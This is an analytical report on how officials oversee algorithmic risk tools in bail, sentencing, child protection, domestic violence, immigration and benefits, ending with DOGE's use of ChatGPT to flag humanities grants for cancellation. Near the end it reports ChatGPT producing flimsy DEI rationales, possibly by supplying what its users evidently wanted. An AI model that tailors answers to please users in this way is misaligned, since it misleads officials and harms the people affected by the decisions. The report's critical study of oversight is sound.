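No court in the trial made decisions using the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The judge and the PSA are right or wrong together when they agree, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In 195 of the 943 cases without the printout, the PSA recommended cash and the judge granted a signature bond, and the outcomes of these cases are on record. Suppose that 60 of these defendants reoffended. The judge would then have been right in 135 cases and the PSA in 60, a difference of 75 in the judge's favor.

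In another 89 cases the judge required cash and the PSA recommended a signature bond, so it is unknown whether these defendants would have reoffended on a signature bond. The judge's lead grows to 164 if all of them would have, and the PSA leads by 14 if none would have. Outcomes from the other group of cases narrow this range, because the judge in that group granted signature bonds to a larger share of the defendants classified as safe by the PSA.

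Ben-Michael and colleagues found the real ranges narrow enough to conclude that always following the PSA would have produced more false positives than the judge deciding alone. For new violent crime, it would also have produced more total errors. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the unaided judge required it from about 25%.

This difference partly reflects the threshold. If the county had set its rules to recommend cash bail less often, the same scores would have produced fewer false positives. The result therefore shows that the county's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and less accurate by some measures, but not that the judge predicted behaviour better.

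The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues vary how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, a ratio that corresponds to *D*/*R* in the bail formula. For violent crime, they can show that the judge alone was better if this ratio is at least 0.35, meaning that unnecessary cash bail is at least about a third as bad as a violent crime that follows a signature bond. Many people would put the ratio lower. If the crime is considered ten times as bad, for example, the data are compatible with either being better. For missed court dates, they can show that the judge was better only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. They could not show that the PSA was better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

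They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, and asked it to choose between the two kinds of release. Llama 3 chose cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The test used one model and one prompt, with no information from the courtroom, so the result is weak evidence of what other models could do.

Finally, the researchers searched for a simple rule on when to show the judge the recommendation. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants who had fairly high scores for missing court and new crime and were also flagged for violence. Compared with never showing it, this rule would have reduced errors by about one case in a hundred.

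### Sentencing in Virginia and bail in Kentucky

Most courts adopted risk scores without a controlled experiment, so researchers look for natural experiments, such as a cut-off score above which the recommendation changes. Defendants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in the length of sentences at that point is probably due to the recommendation. Comparing the same courts before and after a reform usually gives weaker evidence, because other things may change at the same time.

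Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. According to Lee and colleagues, Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The public safety gains the designers expected did not appear.

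Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool suggested, and that Black defendants received longer sentences than it suggested. They suggest that bias against people outside the judge's own group may explain the longer sentences.

Leniency towards young defendants is difficult to assess. Young people tend to reoffend more, so a judge who cared only about preventing crime would be wrong to ignore their high risk scores. But a judge may know this and still think that a nineteen-year-old deserves less punishment than a forty-year-old for the same act. Researchers who assess sentences only by later crime will count this leniency as an error. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, because the judge has aims that the researchers have not measured.

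Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations to keep offenders out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score. If judges imprisoned people partly because of real dangers that the score did not reflect, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

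In Kentucky, a bail reform used risk scores to set a recommended default for each defendant. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) found that judges departed from the default towards harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for white defendants whose recorded facts were similar. Lee and colleagues point out that the judges' discretion increased the racial gap in pretrial detention. Judges may have known things about the defendants that were not recorded, but this could explain the more frequent harsh departures only if the unrecorded information was generally less favourable for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same recorded facts.

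This looks very like selective adherence in real decisions, and an audit of the score alone would miss it.

### Whether an algorithm could do better than judges

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and asked what would have happened if the model had decided whom to release. They chose a setting where, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. This reduces the omitted payoff problem, because judges had fewer legitimate reasons to depart from a good prediction.

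To deal with missing outcomes, they used the fact that courts had assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants at random, so the two groups are alike. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The algorithm then selects the ten highest-scoring defendants among the lenient judge's 90 for detention. If six of those ten missed court, 12 of the remaining 80 did too. The algorithm would therefore release as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer failures to appear, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

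This method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain, because none of them has a known outcome. For this group, Kleinberg and co-authors tried several assumptions about how much the judges knew that was not in the data.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that its algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It found that the algorithm could achieve either result while reducing racial disparities.

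The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants, releasing people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the full range of predicted risk instead of detaining the next riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people who faced a serious charge as dangerous.

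Ashesh Rambachan's more cautious reanalysis of the same data (2024) made weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide where judges made such mistakes was better than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether it was better to let the algorithm make every decision depended on how one weighed the two kinds of error.

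These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the PSA did worse than the judge, but the algorithms were different. Kleinberg and co-authors used a complex model made up of many decision trees, while the PSA adds up points. Kleinberg's team could also choose how many people their algorithm detained, whereas the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. The Dane County judge may also have been better than most.

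A simulation of this kind also cannot show how judges would decide after seeing the algorithm's output. A judge who gives too much weight to the current charge may continue to do so even with an accurate score in the file. The improvement an algorithm could achieve by deciding alone is therefore a poor guide to the improvement from one that advises a judge.

### When officials depart from the score

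Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied the quality of judges' overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They too used random assignment of cases to judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. An average over all the judges would hide these differences, because good and bad overrides would partly cancel out.

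To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers then collected facts from the case reports, including the defendant's address, any aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did not help much to predict misconduct.

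Both groups of judges therefore used information from outside the score, but they chose different information. This supports part of the argument for human judgment, since the algorithm had missed relevant facts. It also suggests that giving judges more facts will not help those who pick the wrong ones. The study covered only 62 judges, so its account of what distinguishes the two groups is tentative.

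Child protection provides a more direct test of whether officials notice a wrong output. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child abuse and neglect hotline use a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) examined cases in which a technical fault had made the system display wrong scores. They found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

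The court studies are a weaker test of this because they include no independent measure of whether a particular score was wrong. In Allegheny County, the researchers could compare the score the system displayed with the one it should have displayed. The staff could also compare the displayed score with the caller's account of what had happened.

However, even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate. The study shows that staff could tell to some extent when the software had gone wrong, but not that they could tell which children were in danger. Staff were also less likely to follow wrong scores, but this does not mean they caught all of them. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the earlier condition means that review reduces errors only if staff are more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. This threshold is too strict if screeners sometimes have good reason to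 depart from a correctly calculated score.

A second study of the county's staff, by Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors (2022), compared the shares of reports about Black and white children that were investigated. The gap would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone and was 9% with the staff's decisions. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' departures had widened the racial gap. A narrower gap does not by itself show that staff chose the right reports to investigate. If nobody investigates a report, abuse may continue unrecorded, so the unseen-outcome problem affects child protection as well as bail.

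### How much officials defer

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that risk assessments had only modest effects on judges' decisions. They also conclude that judges do not appear to rely on the assessments too much, citing frequent overrides in several studies and the declining influence of the scores in Virginia. They think this should ease fears that the technology causes automation bias. Green's review of human oversight was much less reassuring.

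However, frequent overrides are weak evidence against automation bias. A judge could reject a quarter of all recommendations because they seem too harsh and still accept most of the mistaken ones. Testing for the bias requires knowing which outputs were wrong. The Allegheny County study meets this condition, and its results are encouraging, but it covers only one hotline and one kind of fault.

The decline in Virginia also has more than one possible explanation. Judges may have noticed where the tool failed and stopped relying on it there, or they may just have lost interest in it. Either way, they did not show the growing dependence one would expect if habit gradually replaced judgment.

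Some studies have found larger effects on decisions than the Dane County trial did. Jodi Viljoen and co-authors (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk assessment than without one. If 40% of defendants would otherwise have been locked up, this would lower the share to about 30%, a reduction that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as small. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and co-authors rated the evidence as weak. The Dane County trial had a much better design, but it doesn't show whether judges elsewhere would have responded more strongly.

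The officials in the field studies also had evidence that the score did not include, such as lawyers' arguments or a caller's report. The results may not apply to a benefits officer who has only a few minutes and a screen that shows little besides the score.

Officials may also exercise discretion before they reach the final decision. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin (2021) observed a large urban police department and a criminal court, and found considerable resistance to algorithmic tools among staff. Lee and colleagues report that where staff did adopt the tools, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation. For example, an official who never overrides a score might still influence it by choosing how to record an ambiguous fact. In a study that compares only scores and final decisions, this would appear as complete agreement.

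## Records of how often officials depart from the output

An agency whose software stores both the output and the final decision can count how often the two match. Officials and critics both cite this agreement rate as evidence of how much people still decide. Published figures range from about 78% to more than 99%, but they cover different periods and measure different things. Even an accurate agreement rate does not show whether staff catch the system's mistakes.

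### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, each with two possible results, and gets 50 wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those 50, while another overrides 50 outputs at random. Both agree with the system 95% of the time. But because only 5% of the outputs are wrong, the second reviewer on average corrects about 2.5 errors and changes about 47.5 correct results to wrong ones.

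| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Override rate among wrong outputs | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the 50 wrong outputs | 95% | 100% | 0 |
| Overrides 50 outputs at random | 95% | 5% | 95 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 50 |

The useful figures are how often officials override wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones. These are *h* and *f* in the earlier condition for whether review reduces errors.

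Neither rate can be calculated from an ordinary log, because the log does not record which outputs were wrong. To find out, someone has to re-examine a large sample of files, preferably without seeing the output. If 5% of outputs are wrong, 200 files will contain about ten wrong outputs. If the original official caught five of them, her true rate of catching wrong outputs could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

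### Domestic violence in Spain

Spain's interior ministry has run VioGén, a system for monitoring domestic violence cases, since 2007. When a woman reports a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire with 35 risk indicators. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines the protection she receives.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the risk level the system assigns in 95% of cases. Eticas, a Spanish foundation, carried out the audit without access to the ministry's data. The audit takes the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona and gives no period or number of cases. Elsewhere it applies the 95% to officers instead of cases, which would be a different finding. Officials gave a similar figure to The New York Times, whose investigation The Star published as *An algorithm told police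 she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Police behaviour may have been stable for a decade, or the officials may have been repeating an old number. The 2014 figure also predates the version of the questionnaire that the ministry introduced in 2019.

Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a level is too high has to leave it, and the case counts towards the 95% as agreement. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the police protocol in force since 30 June 2025, keeps this rule and lets officers raise the level when they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover. The protocol also abolishes the lowest of the five levels, which will make new figures hard to compare with old ones.

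Officers can also influence the level before it becomes final. They may complete the questionnaire as often as necessary within 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the police report. This is meant to reduce "don't know" answers. But an officer who doubts a low level could reconsider an ambiguous answer, and if the level then rises, the record will show that she accepted the output.

Raising a risk level creates work for the police because each level carries compulsory protective measures and a deadline for reassessment. After the first follow-up, the deadline is 30 days for a medium-risk case, seven days for a high-risk case and 72 hours for an extreme-risk case. According to Eticas, the developers of an earlier version considered the resources available for protection when they set the thresholds. An officer who raises many levels therefore asks her unit to provide more protection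 than its planners expected.

About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported being harmed again, according to ministry figures reported by The Star. Some women in any low-risk group will be attacked even if the estimates are accurate, so these figures do not show that 8% or 14% of the outputs were wrong. Assessing the officers' judgment would require comparing women whose risk level an officer raised with women whose officer left the same original level unchanged. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because extra protection may prevent an attack and make a justified increase look unnecessary.

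The New York Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after a VioGén assessment, and found that 55 of them (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. But according to figures in the Eticas audit, these two levels made up about 87% of active cases in 2021. On those numbers, women at the higher levels were roughly five times as likely to be killed as women at these two, even though they received more protection. This suggests that the levels distinguish women in more danger from women in less, though the calculation is rough. The 98 women are fewer than half of the 247 killed after an assessment since 2007, and the ministry declined to disclose the levels of all 247. It objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

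### Immigration detention in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since the early 2010s. According to a court document in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, an officer asks each newly detained person dozens of questions, which can take 30 minutes or more. The tool then makes a recommendation, which the officer can accept or override.

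ICE officers overrode nearly 22% of the risk assessment tool's decisions in its first year and 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, according to a 2015 government review cited in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. Because agreement also rises when programmers adjust the software to match what officers already do, the drop does not show that officers became more deferential. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 successive versions of the algorithm. They argue that the algorithm and its users' preferences adapted to each other, which blurred the line between objective and subjective decisions.

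A change in 2017 provides better evidence of the tool's influence. Until then, the tool could recommend detention, recommend release, or refer the case to a supervisor, but that year ICE removed the option to recommend release. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman used the suddenness of this change to estimate its effect and found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

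*Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, although the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. If officers had been judging each case independently of the recommendation, they should have overridden it often enough to make up for the missing release recommendations and keep releases near 10%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release, so the fall in releases may reflect pressure from supervisors as well as officers' trust in the tool. ICE also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the missing release recommendations may not account for the whole effect.

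The chance of release for people in custody had halved, but an official watching only the override rate would have seen a small increase in disagreement.

Later figures cover narrower groups. The Intercept (2020), reporting on a lawsuit against ICE, found that the agency's New York field office had departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1% of the time since 2017. HSToday summarises an inspector general's report on fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended detaining. That is about 3.5%, though the article gives it as 3%.

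| Period | Departures from the tool | Cases counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of use | Nearly 22% | The tool's decisions | Vice |
| After the 2014 changes | 7.6% | The tool's decisions | Vice |
| 2017 to early 2020 | Under 1% | New York field office | The Intercept |
| Fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | About 3.5% | Recommendations to detain, where ICE released the person | HSToday |

These rates do not form a trend. The first two come from a period when the tool could recommend release, so an officer could depart from its recommendation in either direction. The New York figure covers one office, and the last row counts only releases.

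The inspector general also checked a sample of 266 releases that went against the recommendation and found that 190, or 71%, lacked sufficient justification. An unexplained release may still have been correct, because an officer can have a good reason and fail to write it down. The figure also doesn't show whether officers had better reasons for the detentions.

In *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, the inspector general recommends that ICE tell officers how to document their reasons, especially when they depart from the tool's recommendation. Written reasons make overrides easier to check. But if accepting a recommendation requires less explanation than overriding it, busy officers have a reason to accept it.

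### The effort of disagreeing

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies fixed rules to immigration records and suggests which case and action staff should consider next. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff accepts or rejects each one, and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that the tool is not trained and does no profiling.

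The absence of targets removes one pressure to agree, but rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting one. The Guardian reported in November 2024, based on the tool's training manuals, that staff must explain a rejection in writing but can accept a recommendation without giving a reason. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) challenges the Home Office's use of such tools.

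When rejecting a recommendation takes longer than accepting it, lack of time can limit the override rate, whatever the official thinks. Suppose accepting takes one minute and rejecting takes six. An official with 60 recommendations and 90 minutes needs 60 minutes to accept them all, and each rejection adds five. She can reject at most six, so her agreement rate cannot fall below 90% if she finishes the work. Her manager might take that 90% as a sign that the recommendations are good.

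One remedy is to require a short reason for acceptances as well, although staff could soon settle on a standard phrase. The agency could also stop requiring reasons for rejections, but it would then lose information about where the tool goes wrong. To test staff opinion more fairly, it could record how long each choice takes and compare how often officials with more and less time override the tool.

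Job centres in Poland used a questionnaire to place each unemployed person in one of three profiles, which determined the help available. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. It also reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

These percentages describe how the system distributed people, not how often staff agreed with it. A low rate of changes in such a system could reflect how hard they are to make. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. These figures count job centres, not individual caseworkers, but they show that many offices were applying results from a system in which they had little confidence.

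*How Context Matters*, a study of how Polish caseworkers oversaw the algorithm, examines the context in which they work, including policy. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on software. In Poland, context seems a better starting point than automation bias. A caseworker may see the contrary evidence and believe it but still leave the profile unchanged because changing it is difficult, a problem that training her to be more sceptical of computers would not fix.

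### How many files fit into a day

Time also limits what an official can do. For example, an official who has seven hours to settle 40 cases, and needs 25 minutes to read a full file, can read at most 16 files in full. If she reads 16, she has 20 minutes left for the other 24 cases, or 50 seconds each.

The agreement rate is a poor measure of how a lack of time affects an official's review. Suppose an official has 40 files but time to read only 16, and has no way of telling which to choose. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, and she catches every error in the files she reads and none in the others, she will catch on average 0.8 of the two expected errors. Her agreement rate will be 98%, compared with 95% if she had time to read every file, but she will override only 40% of the wrong outputs instead of all of them.

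She may be able to choose her 16 files well, for example by starting with those that contain conflicting information. Some errors are obvious at a glance, and even a careful reader misses others. The calculation gives only the number of files she can read, and the experiments on time pressure suggest that officials would differ in how they used the remaining time.

In some parts of Spain, one police officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, according to a police union quoted in The Star. A commander in Seville reported about 20 new cases a day. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied more on the automated levels when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but it gives no rates before and after. Researchers could check this if the ministry published the share of levels that officers raised, broken down by caseload.

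The best-known figure on review time concerns a private company, the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through an automated system. At that speed, a doctor could refuse 21,000 claims in a seven-hour day. Some claims may have received more time, since two minutes on one claim in a hundred and none on the others would give the same average, but in either case hardly any claimants had a doctor read their file.

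A record of time can show that an official did not read a file, since nobody can read a medical file in a second. A 99% agreement rate is weaker evidence of this because it is compatible with careful review of a very accurate system. However, a long time on the record does not prove that the official read the file, as she may have left it open for 25 minutes while she answered the telephone. Time per case also matters little where the law allows only one answer and the official just has to check a date.

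These limits depend on staffing as much as on software. An agency could give each official fewer cases, but it would need separate evidence that this helps.

### Systems that choose which cases to review

When software only selects cases for attention, staff have no proposed result to accept or reject, so an agreement rate has little meaning. The nearest equivalent is the share of selected cases in which staff find something wrong.

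The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model of this kind in 2026. The model helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, go to a Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether the payments are correct. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says its staff will always decide the selected cases and the model neither changes payments nor closes claims. The department also says Targeted Case Reviews have saved £1.7 billion, but that figure covers the reviews in general, so it is not evidence that the model works.

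Critics are more concerned about who gets selected. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. It also reports that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so about four in five of the claimants reviewed were being paid correctly. The department will not disclose some of the model's criteria, to protect the benefit system from fraud, so claimants may have difficulty finding out why they were selected.

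The 21% is hard to interpret without knowing how common errors are among all claimants. Suppose the model selects 200 of 1,000 claims for review, and staff find errors in 42 of them, or 21%. If 100 of the 1,000 claims contain an error, a random selection of 200 would have found about 20, so the model has roughly doubled the yield. If 210 contain an error, the model has done no better than chance. In the first case, 58 errors also remain among the 800 claims that nobody reviewed, however well staff decided the other 200.

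Assessing the trial would require comparing the results of the model's selections with those of a random sample and of the department's existing method, with separate figures for disabled, older and foreign claimants. It would also help to know how many errors were underpayments, how long the reviews took and what happened to people's payments during them. The permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, has said that the department will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected, but the public cannot judge its performance unless the department says what it expected.

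In January 2026, the US government began a more intrusive trial in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Medicare had previously required advance approval for only a few services. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, technology companies use AI and human reviewers to check requests for certain other treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. These include skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, which the government considers particularly prone to fraud and waste. According to Mondaq (2026), the pilot will run for six years in six states.

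WISeR goes further than the British trial because its software helps assess whether the treatment is necessary. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. This statement describes who has formal authority over a refusal, but not how much time the clinicians have or how often they disagree with the software.

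The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, claims that WISeR has produced too many refusals, with approval rates in Texas far below the roughly 92% in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. But the comparison is weak because WISeR covers treatments that CMS chose for their high risk of improper payment. A lower approval rate might reflect wrongful refusals, or it might mean the check is working well. Mondaq also reports that human reviewers approve requests refused by AI more often under WISeR, but it lists the rate as 62% for WISeR and 84% for the comparator, so the comparison is unusable as reported.

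The EFF's point about money is stronger. It says the technology companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from refused care, or as much as $1,000 on a refused $5,000 treatment. A company paid this way has a reason to set a low threshold for refusal and give its reviewers little time, even if each clinician is conscientious. The payment terms don't show whether any company has done so.

In March 2026 the EFF sued CMS for records on the system's design, safeguards and performance, after the agency allegedly failed to answer its request. The EFF did not ask the court to stop the pilot. The most useful records would show, for each company, how many refusals the software proposed, how many a clinician reversed before the patient received an answer, and how long the clinician spent on each file. Independent doctors would also have to re-examine a random sample of approvals and refusals, because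 a clinician who reverses many proposed refusals may still fail to reverse the incorrect ones.

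## Cases in which the official's decision was only formal

Emails and sworn testimony can sometimes show whether the official who signed a decision was free to refuse it, which an agreement rate cannot show. Plenty of both are available for one recent American case. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports research, museums, archives and books. The cancellation letters bore the name of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that President Trump had created within his executive office, had drawn up the list of grants to cancel with help from ChatGPT.

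In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge Colleen McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026. She found that the DOGE staff had made the decisions, not McDonald or the software.

### Choosing the grants

Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chair must normally wait for advice from a council of private citizens before approving or refusing an application. By then, a panel of experts and the agency's staff have also assessed it. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs accept the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trust this process. The chair can still refuse, and can find out how the advice came about. Wolfson could recall only a couple of grant cancellations in about two decades at the agency, and those involved grantees who had not complied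 with the terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies, as far as the law allowed, to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice, and to stop funding what he called gender ideology. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable, but cancelled none at this stage.

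On 12 March two DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted these labels were subjective.

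The next day Wolfson sent the two men the staff's ratings. They used the spreadsheet as a starting point and added grants of their own. For each grant they read a short description and checked the amount and whether any money remained unspent. Cavanaugh testified that they did not read the applications, the reviews or the projects' websites.

Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted each description into ChatGPT and asked whether it "relate[d] at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and be shorter than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

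In the terms used for bail, Fox left the target undefined and set the threshold about as low as possible. Almost any humanities project relates in some way to diversity or inclusion. The limit of 120 characters, about twenty words, left no room for weighing anything. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a museum of ornamental metalwork, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and the restoration of a house from Albany's Dutch colonial period, the last on the ground that the work would celebrate the culture of that time. It answered "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but "No" for a similar series for veterans in West Texas, on the ground that the Texas series focused on veterans.

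McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is plausible but untested. A researcher could resubmit the same descriptions with a neutral question, such as how central DEI is to the project, and count how many answers change. The words "at all" in the original question may explain many of the original answers.

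### The acting chairman's part

Fox combined the staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet that marked each grant "Yes" or "No" for DEI and gave a brief "DEI Rationale". McDonald received the spreadsheet without learning how Fox had produced the rationales. He testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the task. When lawyers showed him some of the rationales, he agreed that they were unsound. One concerned a plan to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps, which ChatGPT had linked to DEI because it would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

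McDonald also had little time. An executive order of 26 February gave agencies 30 days to review their grants and contracts. On 31 March Fox wrote to him that "we're getting pressure from the top" and that DOGE would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House, and called the message a "time pressure tactic". DOGE's lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel. One person spending ten minutes on each would have needed 246 hours, or more than six working weeks. McDonald received the final list only days before the letters went out.

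McDonald did raise objections. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant where the rationale showed no DEI component. He added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation.

DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed in McDonald's signature and sent them from email accounts outside the NEH. One version told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that exceptional circumstances ruled out the usual notification. It did not include the rationale for the particular grant. A museum director who received this letter could not have learned from it that the problem was the word "inclusive" in a description of a whale skeleton exhibit, so she had nothing specific to contest.

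McDonald lacked information about how the rationales were produced and the time to check them. More of either would probably not have saved the grants, because he mainly lacked power. He recognised some of the mistakes anyway, and DOGE overruled him. He could have refused to lend his name, but Fox's message of 31 March also asked him to say if he was "no longer interested", which McMahon read as a sign that DOGE would go ahead with or without him.

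McDonald's objections covered only some of the grants. He did not oppose the whole exercise, and described its aim as "a clean slate". The emails therefore cannot show what would have happened if he had tried to stop the cancellations altogether.

### How much the software changed

ChatGPT's answers seem to have affected which grants survived less than one might expect. McMahon counts 1,057 cancelled grants that DOGE had marked as related to DEI. If DOGE cancelled about 1,477 grants, some 420 were not marked that way. DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, and Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be spared.

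| DEI mark | Cancelled | Kept | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,057 | 0 | 100% |
| No | About 420 | About 40 | About 91% |

DOGE also cancelled about nine in ten of the grants that the software and the staff had cleared, mostly because the Biden administration had awarded them. In the SCHUFA case the court relied on what happened to people with low scores, but judging the label's effect here also requires looking at the grants without it. The figures are rough, and some of the labels came from the NEH staff's ratings. The figures also do not show whether DOGE would have cancelled the labelled grants without ChatGPT, though the cancellation of so many others suggests that it would have cancelled most of them.

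Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE based more than 1,400 grant cancellations on ChatGPT's outputs. The court's count does not support this figure, because the court counted only 1,057 grants marked as DEI.

Fox seems to have wanted the grants cancelled and used ChatGPT to find reasons. He testified that he used it to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, and under questioning he defended its answers. He agreed, for instance, that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was related to DEI. Neither he nor the government could point to a case in which he had read one of ChatGPT's rationales, disagreed with it and spared the grant. Automation bias, or trusting a tool too much, could also explain that record, but it fits his testimony less well. Authority over the grants passed from McDonald to the DOGE staff, who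 used ChatGPT to supply reasons.

### The ruling and the government's defence

McMahon decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. She gave three grounds.

The first was that DOGE had no legal power over the grants. Congress had given that power to the NEH's chairperson, and a president cannot transfer it by executive order. The orders only directed DOGE to advise. In another case, about access to DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory".

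The second ground was freedom of speech. NEH grants pay for the recipients' own work, not for government messages, so officials may not withdraw them because they dislike a viewpoint. McMahon held that DOGE had done this to the projects it associated with DEI. She also held that cancelling grants because the Biden administration had awarded them discriminated on the basis of political association.

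Her third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the Civil War, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with the label, explaining that the film focused on "a singular race". McDonald disagreed with the label, but DOGE cancelled the grant anyway.

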